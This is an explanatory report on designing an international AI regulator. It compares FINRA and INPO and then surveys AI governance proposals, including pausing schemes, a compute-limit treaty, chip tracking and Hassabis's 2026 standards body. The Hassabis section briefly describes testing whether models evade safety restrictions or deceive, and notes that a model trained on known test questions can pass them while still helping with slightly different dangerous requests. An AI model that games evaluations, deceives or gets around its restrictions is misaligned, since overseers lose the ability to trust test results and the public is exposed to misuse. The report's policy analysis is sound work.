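| FINRA's own staff | 3,812 (2026 budget) |
| Operating revenue, after rebates | $1,663.0 million |
| Fines and other income | $77.6 million |
| Restitution ordered for customers | $17.1 million |
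| Routine examinations of firms | 970 |
| People barred from the industry | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |

FINRA chooses firms for routine examination according to risk, and 970 examinations a year are enough to cover about three in ten firms. It also opened or continued more than 6,500 investigations into specific suspicions. Its revenue is about three times the IAEA's regular budget. It has 13% fewer staff than in 2025 because it reorganised and offered voluntary buyouts.

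### Who pays FINRA and who sits on its board

Brokers, not taxpayers, pay for FINRA. In 2025 regulatory fees supplied 60% of operating revenue. Charges for services such as registration and qualification exams brought in 23%, and the other 17% came from contract work, largely for stock exchanges and other regulators. The regulatory fees depend mainly on a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. After rebates they came to $990.9 million. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* reports that member firms had combined revenue of $776.8 billion, so the fees were about 0.13% of that total.

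Large firms therefore pay most of the bill, but not in strict proportion to their size. The charge per registered person falls as a firm's headcount rises. The minimum annual fee is $1,200, which is 0.12% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million and 1.2% for one that takes in $100,000. FINRA raised its fees under a plan its board adopted in March 2024, then collected more than it needed and returned $150 million. The larger of two rebates covered the minimum fee in full, according to *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (Barnes, 2026).

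FINRA budgets each year as if it will collect no fines, and its board or finance committee must separately approve any use of fine money, for purposes such as investor education. If FINRA relied on fines to cover its costs, it would have a reason to find more violations whenever it ran short. It also holds reserves, which came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, and tries to keep them at a year's spending or more.

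FINRA's board normally has 22 governors: the chief executive, 10 from the industry, and 11 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms (at most 150 registered people) elect three, large firms (500 or more) elect three, and those in between elect one. About nine in ten members are small firms, so each large firm has far more say over the elected seats than each small one.

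A majority of public governors does not guarantee a board's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities.

### Complaints about large and small members

Critics have long accused FINRA and its predecessor of going easy on powerful members. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a member firm for decades before his fraud came to light in December 2008. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that he had run the fraud through an investment-advice business, which FINRA had no authority to examine, but conceded that examiners had missed chances to ask more questions. The committee criticized FINRA more strongly over Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold fraudulent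 certificates of deposit, because examiners had received several warnings about him.

Current fines are small relative to the industry's income. Even if the whole $77.6 million were fines, it would equal one cent for every $100 of members' revenue. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% in a year after a decade of steady decline. FINRA replies that it bases fines on the facts of each case and has no target for them. It has also expanded a programme under which firms fix problems informally before a case begins. Fewer cases could mean better conduct, earlier repair or weaker policing, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

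Expulsion is also a less believable threat against a very large firm than a small one. A broker with millions of accounts cannot close without disrupting its customers and the markets it trades in, so FINRA has to rely mainly on fines and action against individuals.

Small firms complain about the fixed costs of compliance. A broker with ten employees needs written supervisory procedures, a compliance chief and an anti-money-laundering programme, just as a bank's brokerage arm does, but has far less revenue to cover them. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms at the time of the merger and now has about 3,200. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that FINRA's chief economist describes "a concentration in firms", even as the number of registered people grows. Regulation is only one possible cause, because technology and falling commissions also favour scale. FINRA points to its risk-based examinations,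 its current effort to remove unnecessary rules, and fees that are near their lowest share of members' revenue in 15 years. Those fees don't include the cost of complying, which is most of what small firms object to.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a small broker in Salt Lake City, has made the most far-reaching legal challenge to FINRA. In 2019 FINRA charged the firm with misusing customers' assets and imposing unreasonable fees. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered that Alpine be expelled, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the conduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA and in October 2022 also sued, arguing that FINRA is unconstitutional. In April 2023 FINRA opened a fast-track case to expel the firm immediately. It had found that Alpine violated the order to stop the conduct more than 35,000 times and took over $4 million in unreasonable fees, according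 to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

Alpine argued that FINRA uses governmental power without being part of the government. If FINRA is in effect a federal agency, the president should control its senior officers. If it is private, Congress may have given it more power than the Constitution allows a private body. In 2023 appeals judge Justin Walker called the point about executive power "a serious argument", according to Carlton Fields' *DC Circuit Deals Shocking Blow to FINRA Enforcement*. But later that year, in the Kim case, Judge Ana Reyes said that "no court has ever held" FINRA or its relationship with the SEC unconstitutional, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge lets Finra proceed with enforcement action against broker*.

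In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a partial victory by barring FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision. WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* explains that expulsion shuts a firm out of the securities business, and that the court thought a private body probably could not do this on its own authority. FINRA then changed its rules to delay fast-track expulsions until the SEC can review them. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

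The wider claims went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed the suit on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private organisation and that the SEC supervises it closely enough, since the SEC can rewrite any FINRA rule and reverse its disciplinary decisions. She found she had no jurisdiction over the remaining claim, that firms facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury. Alpine would have to take that claim straight to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

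Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on evidence FINRA gathered in its own proceedings. Howell answered that a firm can take the SEC's decision to a court of appeals, and that either the SEC or the court can reverse the sanction.

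Other cases still raise the jury question. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must give people a jury trial when it seeks fines for fraud. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about FINRA's trials without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). A month later Andrews and Morgan (2026) asked the Washington appeals court to throw out an SEC order in another case, which FINRA has joined, in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*.

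So far the courts have allowed FINRA its powers largely because the SEC can overrule it. SEC review protects firms from a private body dominated by their competitors, but it takes time. Alpine was still in court more than six years after FINRA's complaint.

### Inspection by peers

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised both the operators and the regulator, and the power companies founded INPO before the end of the year. All 22 organisations licensed to run or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States belong to it, according to the chapter INPO wrote about itself for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

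INPO spends about $110 million a year, most of it from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member companies, while a council of outsiders can only advise. About 305 of its roughly 375 staff are permanent, and power companies lend the others for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people for shorter assignments in 2025. Members contribute skilled labour as well as dues, and the people they lend return with knowledge of how other plants work.

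INPO sends a large team to each plant about every four years and a smaller one midway between. The large team has 18 to 25 experts, many of them from other companies' plants. They watch maintenance and, where possible, a refuelling shutdown, and they test control-room crews on simulated emergencies. INPO's teams compare the plant with the best practice in the industry, which is often stricter than the federal rules that NRC inspectors check it against.

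At the end, the team briefs the company's chief executive and the plant receives a score from 1, the best, to 5. Neither the score nor the report is made public, even to people who live near the plant. INPO argues that staff speak frankly only if they know that outsiders will not use their words against them. However, if the company has not reported a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it.

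A low rating has consequences within the industry. In the 1980s, chief executives saw one another's ratings at closed annual meetings. A member that ignores INPO can expect its chief executive to get a call from INPO's, followed by an approach to its board of directors and finally suspension.

Scores also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies own jointly, have told INPO to give the insurer their evaluation reports. The blogger Devanney writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, suspension could threaten a plant's ability to operate, even though INPO has no legal power to close it.

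### "Hostages of Each Other"

Under INPO, reactor operators let competitors' employees look for faults in their plants, which companies do not usually do. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributed INPO's success to the operators' dependence on one another. The public and politicians did not distinguish carefully between reactor owners, so another serious accident anywhere could bring new rules, cancelled projects and perhaps forced closures for everyone. A careful company therefore had a strong interest in how the worst one ran its plant. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and found appalling safety practices from before 1979.

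The Price-Anderson Act also ties the operators together financially, because every reactor owner in the country has to contribute when damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. Devanney considers this the main reason for INPO and calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". That is doubtful for 1979, when INPO was founded and an owner risked only about $5 million per reactor. Rees's account fits the founding better, because the industry stood to lose far more from a second accident than its share of the compensation. Today an owner risks about $160 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

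Shared exposure gives each company a reason to pay for inspections of the others and to accept inspections of its own plants in return. It does not by itself make a company careful, because an owner that skimps on maintenance keeps all the savings while the others bear part of the damage.

It also mattered that most power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and charged prices set by state regulators, so a company that revealed a fault or shared a better procedure lost no customers to a rival. In terms of the two-developer example, companies had little to gain by racing. Some plants now compete to sell electricity, and INPO says their owners still value sharing safety information. But it forbids members to use that information for competitive advantage and excludes data on power markets from what they share.

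### Did INPO make plants safer?

American plants perform better than they did in 1980, when they produced less than 60% of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. INPO now puts the median plant above 93% on a slightly different measure, availability. It also reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows and that far fewer plants score poorly. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO calls its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating problems by 2030 challenging.

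These figures do not isolate INPO's contribution. Every US operator joined, so there are no similar plants without peer inspection to compare, and the NRC changed at the same time. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the 1979 accident "prompted more regulations and greater enforcement". *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links safer plants to the end of the favourable regulatory and political treatment the industry had enjoyed since 1954, which would give much of the credit to outside pressure.

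The industry itself also cites several causes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) lists the companies' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's decision to focus on the largest risks. Jeff Place of INPO gives the plants' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Operators also had decades to learn, and a plant that avoids breakdowns earns more money.

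Peer inspection has missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage as it grew. The following year, INPO started special visits to look for such corrosion. The best-supported view is that INPO helped by spreading good practice quickly, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

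### Why members obeyed

Both bodies control something their members need. A law dating from 1983 bars brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to FINRA. For a nuclear operator outside INPO, the obstacle is more likely to be getting insurance. Persuasion is more effective when a member has no alternative, and the Maloney Act's original trade discount suggests that a commercial advantage can partly substitute for a legal requirement.

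A regulator also has to be ready to act when persuasion fails. INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to improve its management, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and its two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had shut the plant. FINRA needs the SEC for a different reason. Without the SEC's review, courts would probably strike down FINRA's power to expel firms.

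The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, extended peer inspection to plants around the world. It can inspect and advise, but it has no international counterpart of the NRC to turn to. INPO runs the association's Atlanta centre, whose members include two Chinese companies, and reports that US export controls have reduced what it can share with the association in recent years.

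Brokers are much less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear operators are. A large fraud may frighten investors away from the whole market, but it may also send the guilty firm's customers to its competitors. FINRA therefore relies on compulsory membership, surveillance and formal penalties. INPO can do more with private criticism because one member's mistakes can badly hurt the others, and members have had little opportunity to win one another's customers.

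## Designs for an AI agency from researchers and OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

FINRA and INPO can both turn to a federal agency when persuasion fails. An international AI agency would have no government above it, so its designers need another way to get developers and countries to comply. OpenAI's early proposal left open how to do this. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers went on to propose agreements among companies, trade restrictions and, in the most drastic plan, military force.

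### OpenAI's inspectorate

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short proposal for governing AI dramatically more capable than a human-level system. They called it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations.

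OpenAI's leaders expected the world to need "something like an IAEA". Any project above a set level of capability or computation would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. The authority would deal with threats to human survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

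The founders gave no figure for the threshold, no list of members and no penalty. They said that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should face no licences or audits, and that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. The threshold was therefore above every system on sale in 2023, including OpenAI's own, and the plan would have placed no burden on the company at first.

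OpenAI's founders also suggested two ways for the leading projects to coordinate. Governments could merge them into one, or everyone could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year, with the new agency's backing. The second option is an early version of pacing. The founders did not say who would define the scale for measuring capability, or whether the limit would apply to followers as well as the leader. Suppose the leader scores 100, a follower scores 50, and the limit is 20% a year. If both are limited and grow at that rate, they reach 120 and 60 after a year, and the follower never catches up. If only the leader is limited, a follower that doubles its score reaches 100 while the leader reaches 120.

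They hoped companies would voluntarily adopt parts of the system first, individual countries would follow, and an international agency would come last. No such agency exists. Koetsier writes in *Surviving SuperIntelligence* that a later OpenAI white paper still includes global governance among its six aims, and that a cynic could read the paper as a company managing its image. In 2026, other company heads returned to the idea with more detailed plans.

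### Eight jobs for an international body

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" can describe bodies that do very different jobs. Two months after OpenAI's post, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight jobs that an international body might do. Four concern the technology itself: supporting safety research, building expert agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier systems, and spreading access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

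The survey assigns these jobs to four possible institutions. A commission would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A public-private partnership would supply advanced AI to countries that cannot build it. A joint laboratory would work on safety, but it could draw scarce researchers away from the companies that have the frontier models. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check compliance, and it is the only one of the four that would be a review body. Governments have come closest to creating the commission. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel has no power to carry out inspections.

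Ho and colleagues consider a bargain similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which countries that accept the rules get access to the partnership's AI. A power reactor and a bomb are different machines, but a single general-purpose model may be able both to repair software and to attack it, so more useful models may also be more dangerous to share.

The survey also describes several degrees of monitoring. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An agency could instead audit national regulators, or send inspectors into large data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. The survey warns that agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

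### Coordinated pausing after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, focuses on companies instead of states. It sets out what should happen when a developer finds that a model has a dangerous ability.

Suppose developer A tests a new model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, which counts as failing the test. A pauses certain work, perhaps further training and the model's release. The other developers learn that a model has dangerous capabilities and pause related work too. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place. Developers resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds, and the process repeats if another model fails.

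Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in why developer B would stop:

- **Voluntary.** Public pressure is the only thing holding B back. A also has a reason to keep quiet, since a warning can lead rivals to speed up, as in Ding's model.
- **By agreement.** The developers promise in advance to pause under defined conditions. B has now given its word, but A still marks its own test and may decide that a bad result was borderline.
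- **Shared auditor.** One auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- **By law.** Developers must run the tests and pause after a failure, and a regulator can punish those that refuse. This reaches companies that would never sign an agreement, but only within the regulator's jurisdiction.

The shared auditor comes closest to a review body. It makes it harder for A to hide a bad result, and B learns of the failure from someone who isn't a competitor. The auditor can also confirm to each developer that the others have stopped. It doesn't have to publish A's scores, though the start of a pause would reveal that a developer had reached a dangerous level. The penalty for breaking the agreement is weak, because the main threat to B is that the other developers would resume work too. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors,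 is another obstacle, and Alaga and Schuett take it seriously.

A pause would burden some developers more than others. A developer a year behind A may have no work at the dangerous level to stop, so it can keep catching up while A waits. That gives it good reason to support the scheme, while A has the most to lose by joining because its models are likely to fail first.

No group of developers has given a shared auditor the power to stop them all. The closest commitment came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. None agreed to stop because of a rival's test result.

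### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, with trade measures to enforce the rules. Each country would keep its own regulator, and the organisation would check whether that regulator had adopted the international standards and could enforce them.

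They suggest three kinds of licence as an example of such standards. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). A company would need one if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, and a data centre would need one if it had more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Licensed data centres could not sell computing time to unlicensed developers.

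The other members would penalize an uncertified country by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could refuse to sell it advanced chips.

Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so any country whose airlines want access to the largest markets has a reason to employ competent inspectors. ICAO also helps countries that fail. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

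The other model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its evaluators review a country's laws and use 11 expected results to judge whether the authorities apply them. The body puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries that are not full members follow the standards because they see it as in their own interest.

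Punishing a violator is costly, so each country usually hopes that another will do it. In the stricter version of their proposal, Trager and colleagues address this by requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A member that kept trading with a violator would then risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could break down if a few key markets left.

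This design avoids two of the IAEA's problems. Domestic regulators would inspect the leading developers, so foreign inspectors would not see their training methods. Cases also would not have to go through the Security Council. According to the report, the council's permanent members shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, but their interests in AI diverge more.

But self-inspection is less convincing to outsiders. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and said that a sign saying the owner had checked the lift might be less credible. The report quotes him to support an optional service in which the organisation would monitor companies directly for countries that asked.

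The trade penalty is also weakest against the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, because few governments could afford to cut off trade with either. It could sway a small country that depends on American, Chinese or European customers. Finding out whether somebody used an uncertified model to design a car part is also harder than turning away an aircraft, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is hard to control at a border. Their plan leaves out military and intelligence AI because they expected progress on arms control to be slower.

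They wanted governments to start the process at a global summit and settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held the first such summit in November 2023. It ended with a joint declaration, but the organisation still does not exist.

### A draft treaty with limits on computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), therefore proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, for a halt that might last decades. The treaty would limit training runs according to how much computation they use.

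| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The draft's main limit would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level Trager and colleagues had suggested for licensing two years earlier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no one could train a similar model again. Before any run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, and the run could use only training methods from an official list. Exceptions would be possible for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

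To enforce these limits, governments would monitor almost all AI chips. The draft measures computing speed in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission, and even broken chips would count until an official certified their destruction.

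The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic rate perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach the reporting level of 10²² operations in just over a week, but need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the reporting level undetected fairly easily, but would need a long time to break the ban.

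Monitoring would be continuous inside declared facilities. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the owner's declared work to check that it gives the same result. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country that suspected a secret site elsewhere could ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

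A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Security Council veto creates the same problem. The draft partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers, offering them asylum, and forbidding countries to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

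It also goes much further than the IAEA on punishment. After a breach, the council could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of any country working towards superintelligence, including one that never signed, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the treaty, compared with three in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would first have to give up or disable its covered chips.

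Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The council's members, at first only the two superpowers, would fund the regular budget. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they suggest starting with joint declarations and confidential exchanges of information. No government has adopted the draft, and its main influence so far has been on research into verification.

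### What takes the place of uranium

Nuclear safeguards depend on material that inspectors can weigh to check whether any is missing. A trained AI model is a computer file, so someone can copy it without removing the original. Running the copy also takes much less computing power than training the model did. MIRI's researchers estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft treaty limits further training of those models but doesn't try to recall them.

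The amount of computation that counts as dangerous also changes over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as they are now, but better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given AI capability to about a third of its previous level each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train it in nine days. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. The same researchers credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold reduction.

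The third difference is that private companies lead in AI and sell it to the public, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to protect trade secrets from the start, an issue that West Germany and Japan raised about nuclear inspections. But a government has more power over a company in its territory than the IAEA has over a state.

Supporters of an agency say it should count chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which can't be copied the way a file can. Few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make nearly all the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could therefore record new chips as they leave a handful of factories.

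This is a good solution to the problem of copying, at least for models that nobody has trained yet. But a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because the same chip can be used for lawful or forbidden work. An agency would therefore need to know both where the chips are and what they are being used for.

### How many chips an agency could find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into three parts: stopping misuse of chips already under control, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider the third the hardest but expect the first two to remain feasible, because inspectors who know where a chip is can cut its power as a last resort, and chip factories are few enough to monitor.

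Using public information, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for just 15%, though it looked only at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the remaining owners but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which is 5% of the total and enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips.

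Finding the buildings depends on spotting the equipment that removes their heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which stand out on a small building. Smaller sites can use ordinary cooling equipment. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. The last column below applies MIRI's assumptions about chip speed to larger clusters.

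| H100s at one site | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could therefore break the treaty's main limit in under two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. Electricity records would not help much, because many customers use 1 megawatt. If a government hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undetected. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the satellite result comes from a single study of public data.

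MIRI's researchers similarly expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips therefore depends on each government searching its own territory honestly, through sales records, compulsory reporting and police work. Such searches may catch a private company, but they do much less to reassure China that the United States is complying, or the United States that China is.

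This evidence bears on the doubts of Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (5 October 2026), he called an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely and verification of a comprehensive ban "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, and how quickly a technology with both civilian and military uses spreads into other systems. He is right about secrecy where sites are small or a state is hiding them. The number of users would seriously hinder any rule about how people use models after release, but it matters much less to a rule about training, because only a few organisations can train a frontier model.

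### What the chips are doing

Several techniques in development would make checks less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies on-site inspection as established but invasive, and a newer method based on signal delay as non-invasive. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Export controls already give governments a reason to try this method, and a later treaty could use the same tools.

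Another approach is to monitor the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the traffic there, which inspectors could later compare with what the owner declared. The method does not require the two sides to trust the same processor, but it does not cover chips that the owner never declared.

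Inspectors could also limit what a cluster can do. With the algorithms of 2025, training required much faster links between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Monitoring built into the chips would eventually replace some visits. Scher and colleagues estimate that a version that could withstand a capable state is two to five years away, and they want inspectors on site until then. They would accept less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. A similar concession to industry limited where IAEA inspectors could go in Iraq.

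All of this gets harder as algorithms improve. At the historical rate, work that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites to find reliably. The draft treaty would therefore restrict the research as well, including work on more efficient training and better chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

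*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how chip monitoring could support such a ban. Inspectors could review training data for forbidden methods and use automated classifiers to look for banned research in requests to AI models. These checks would miss a discovery made in a small secret data centre, but they could stop anyone from using it in the largest facilities, where it would have the most effect.

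## The standards body proposed by Hassabis and the developers' own version

In the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would examine finished models that developers want to offer in the United States. This would require far less monitoring than enforcing MIRI's treaty, which would mean tracking nearly all the world's AI chips.

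A month earlier, the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had temporarily disabled them. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. After these events, a developer may prefer a 30-day review on known terms to a ban that can arrive overnight, even if it doesn't expect the review body to restrain its rivals.

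### A model's path through the review

Under Hassabis's proposal, a developer would have to find out before releasing a new model whether it is "Frontier-class", meaning that it reaches certain scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that the standards body chooses. If the model falls short, the developer could release it without review. Hassabis expects this exemption to cover models from start-ups and universities.

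If the model qualifies, the developer shares it with the body up to 30 days before release, which here means 30 January at the earliest. The essay sets no minimum, so a developer could hand the model over a week before launch.

The body would then test the model, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security is involved. Some tests would measure whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others would examine how it behaves as an agent carrying out tasks on its own, for example whether it tries to get around its safety restrictions or shows signs of deception. The body would also check for good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and producing reasoning that people can read.

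The whole process would be voluntary at first, so a bad result would not block a release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them to be deployed in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests had met that standard.

He also doesn't say what counts as a pass. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. The body could limit this ability, or allow it if the developer's safeguards kept customers from misusing it. The most capable models might fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

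The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the early ones. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on only those questions. The model might then refuse every dangerous request in the test but still help with a slightly different one.

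The frontier threshold would also move to keep pace with AI's progress. Suppose it is a score of 80 this year, and the body reviews a model that scores 85. If the body raises the threshold to 90 next year because the leading models have improved, it won't review a new model that scores 85, although that model is just as useful to an attacker. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have today's cyber capabilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. A threshold that rises with the leading models could exempt some of the models that worry him. A fixed threshold would cover them, but it would also bring in more small developers every year.

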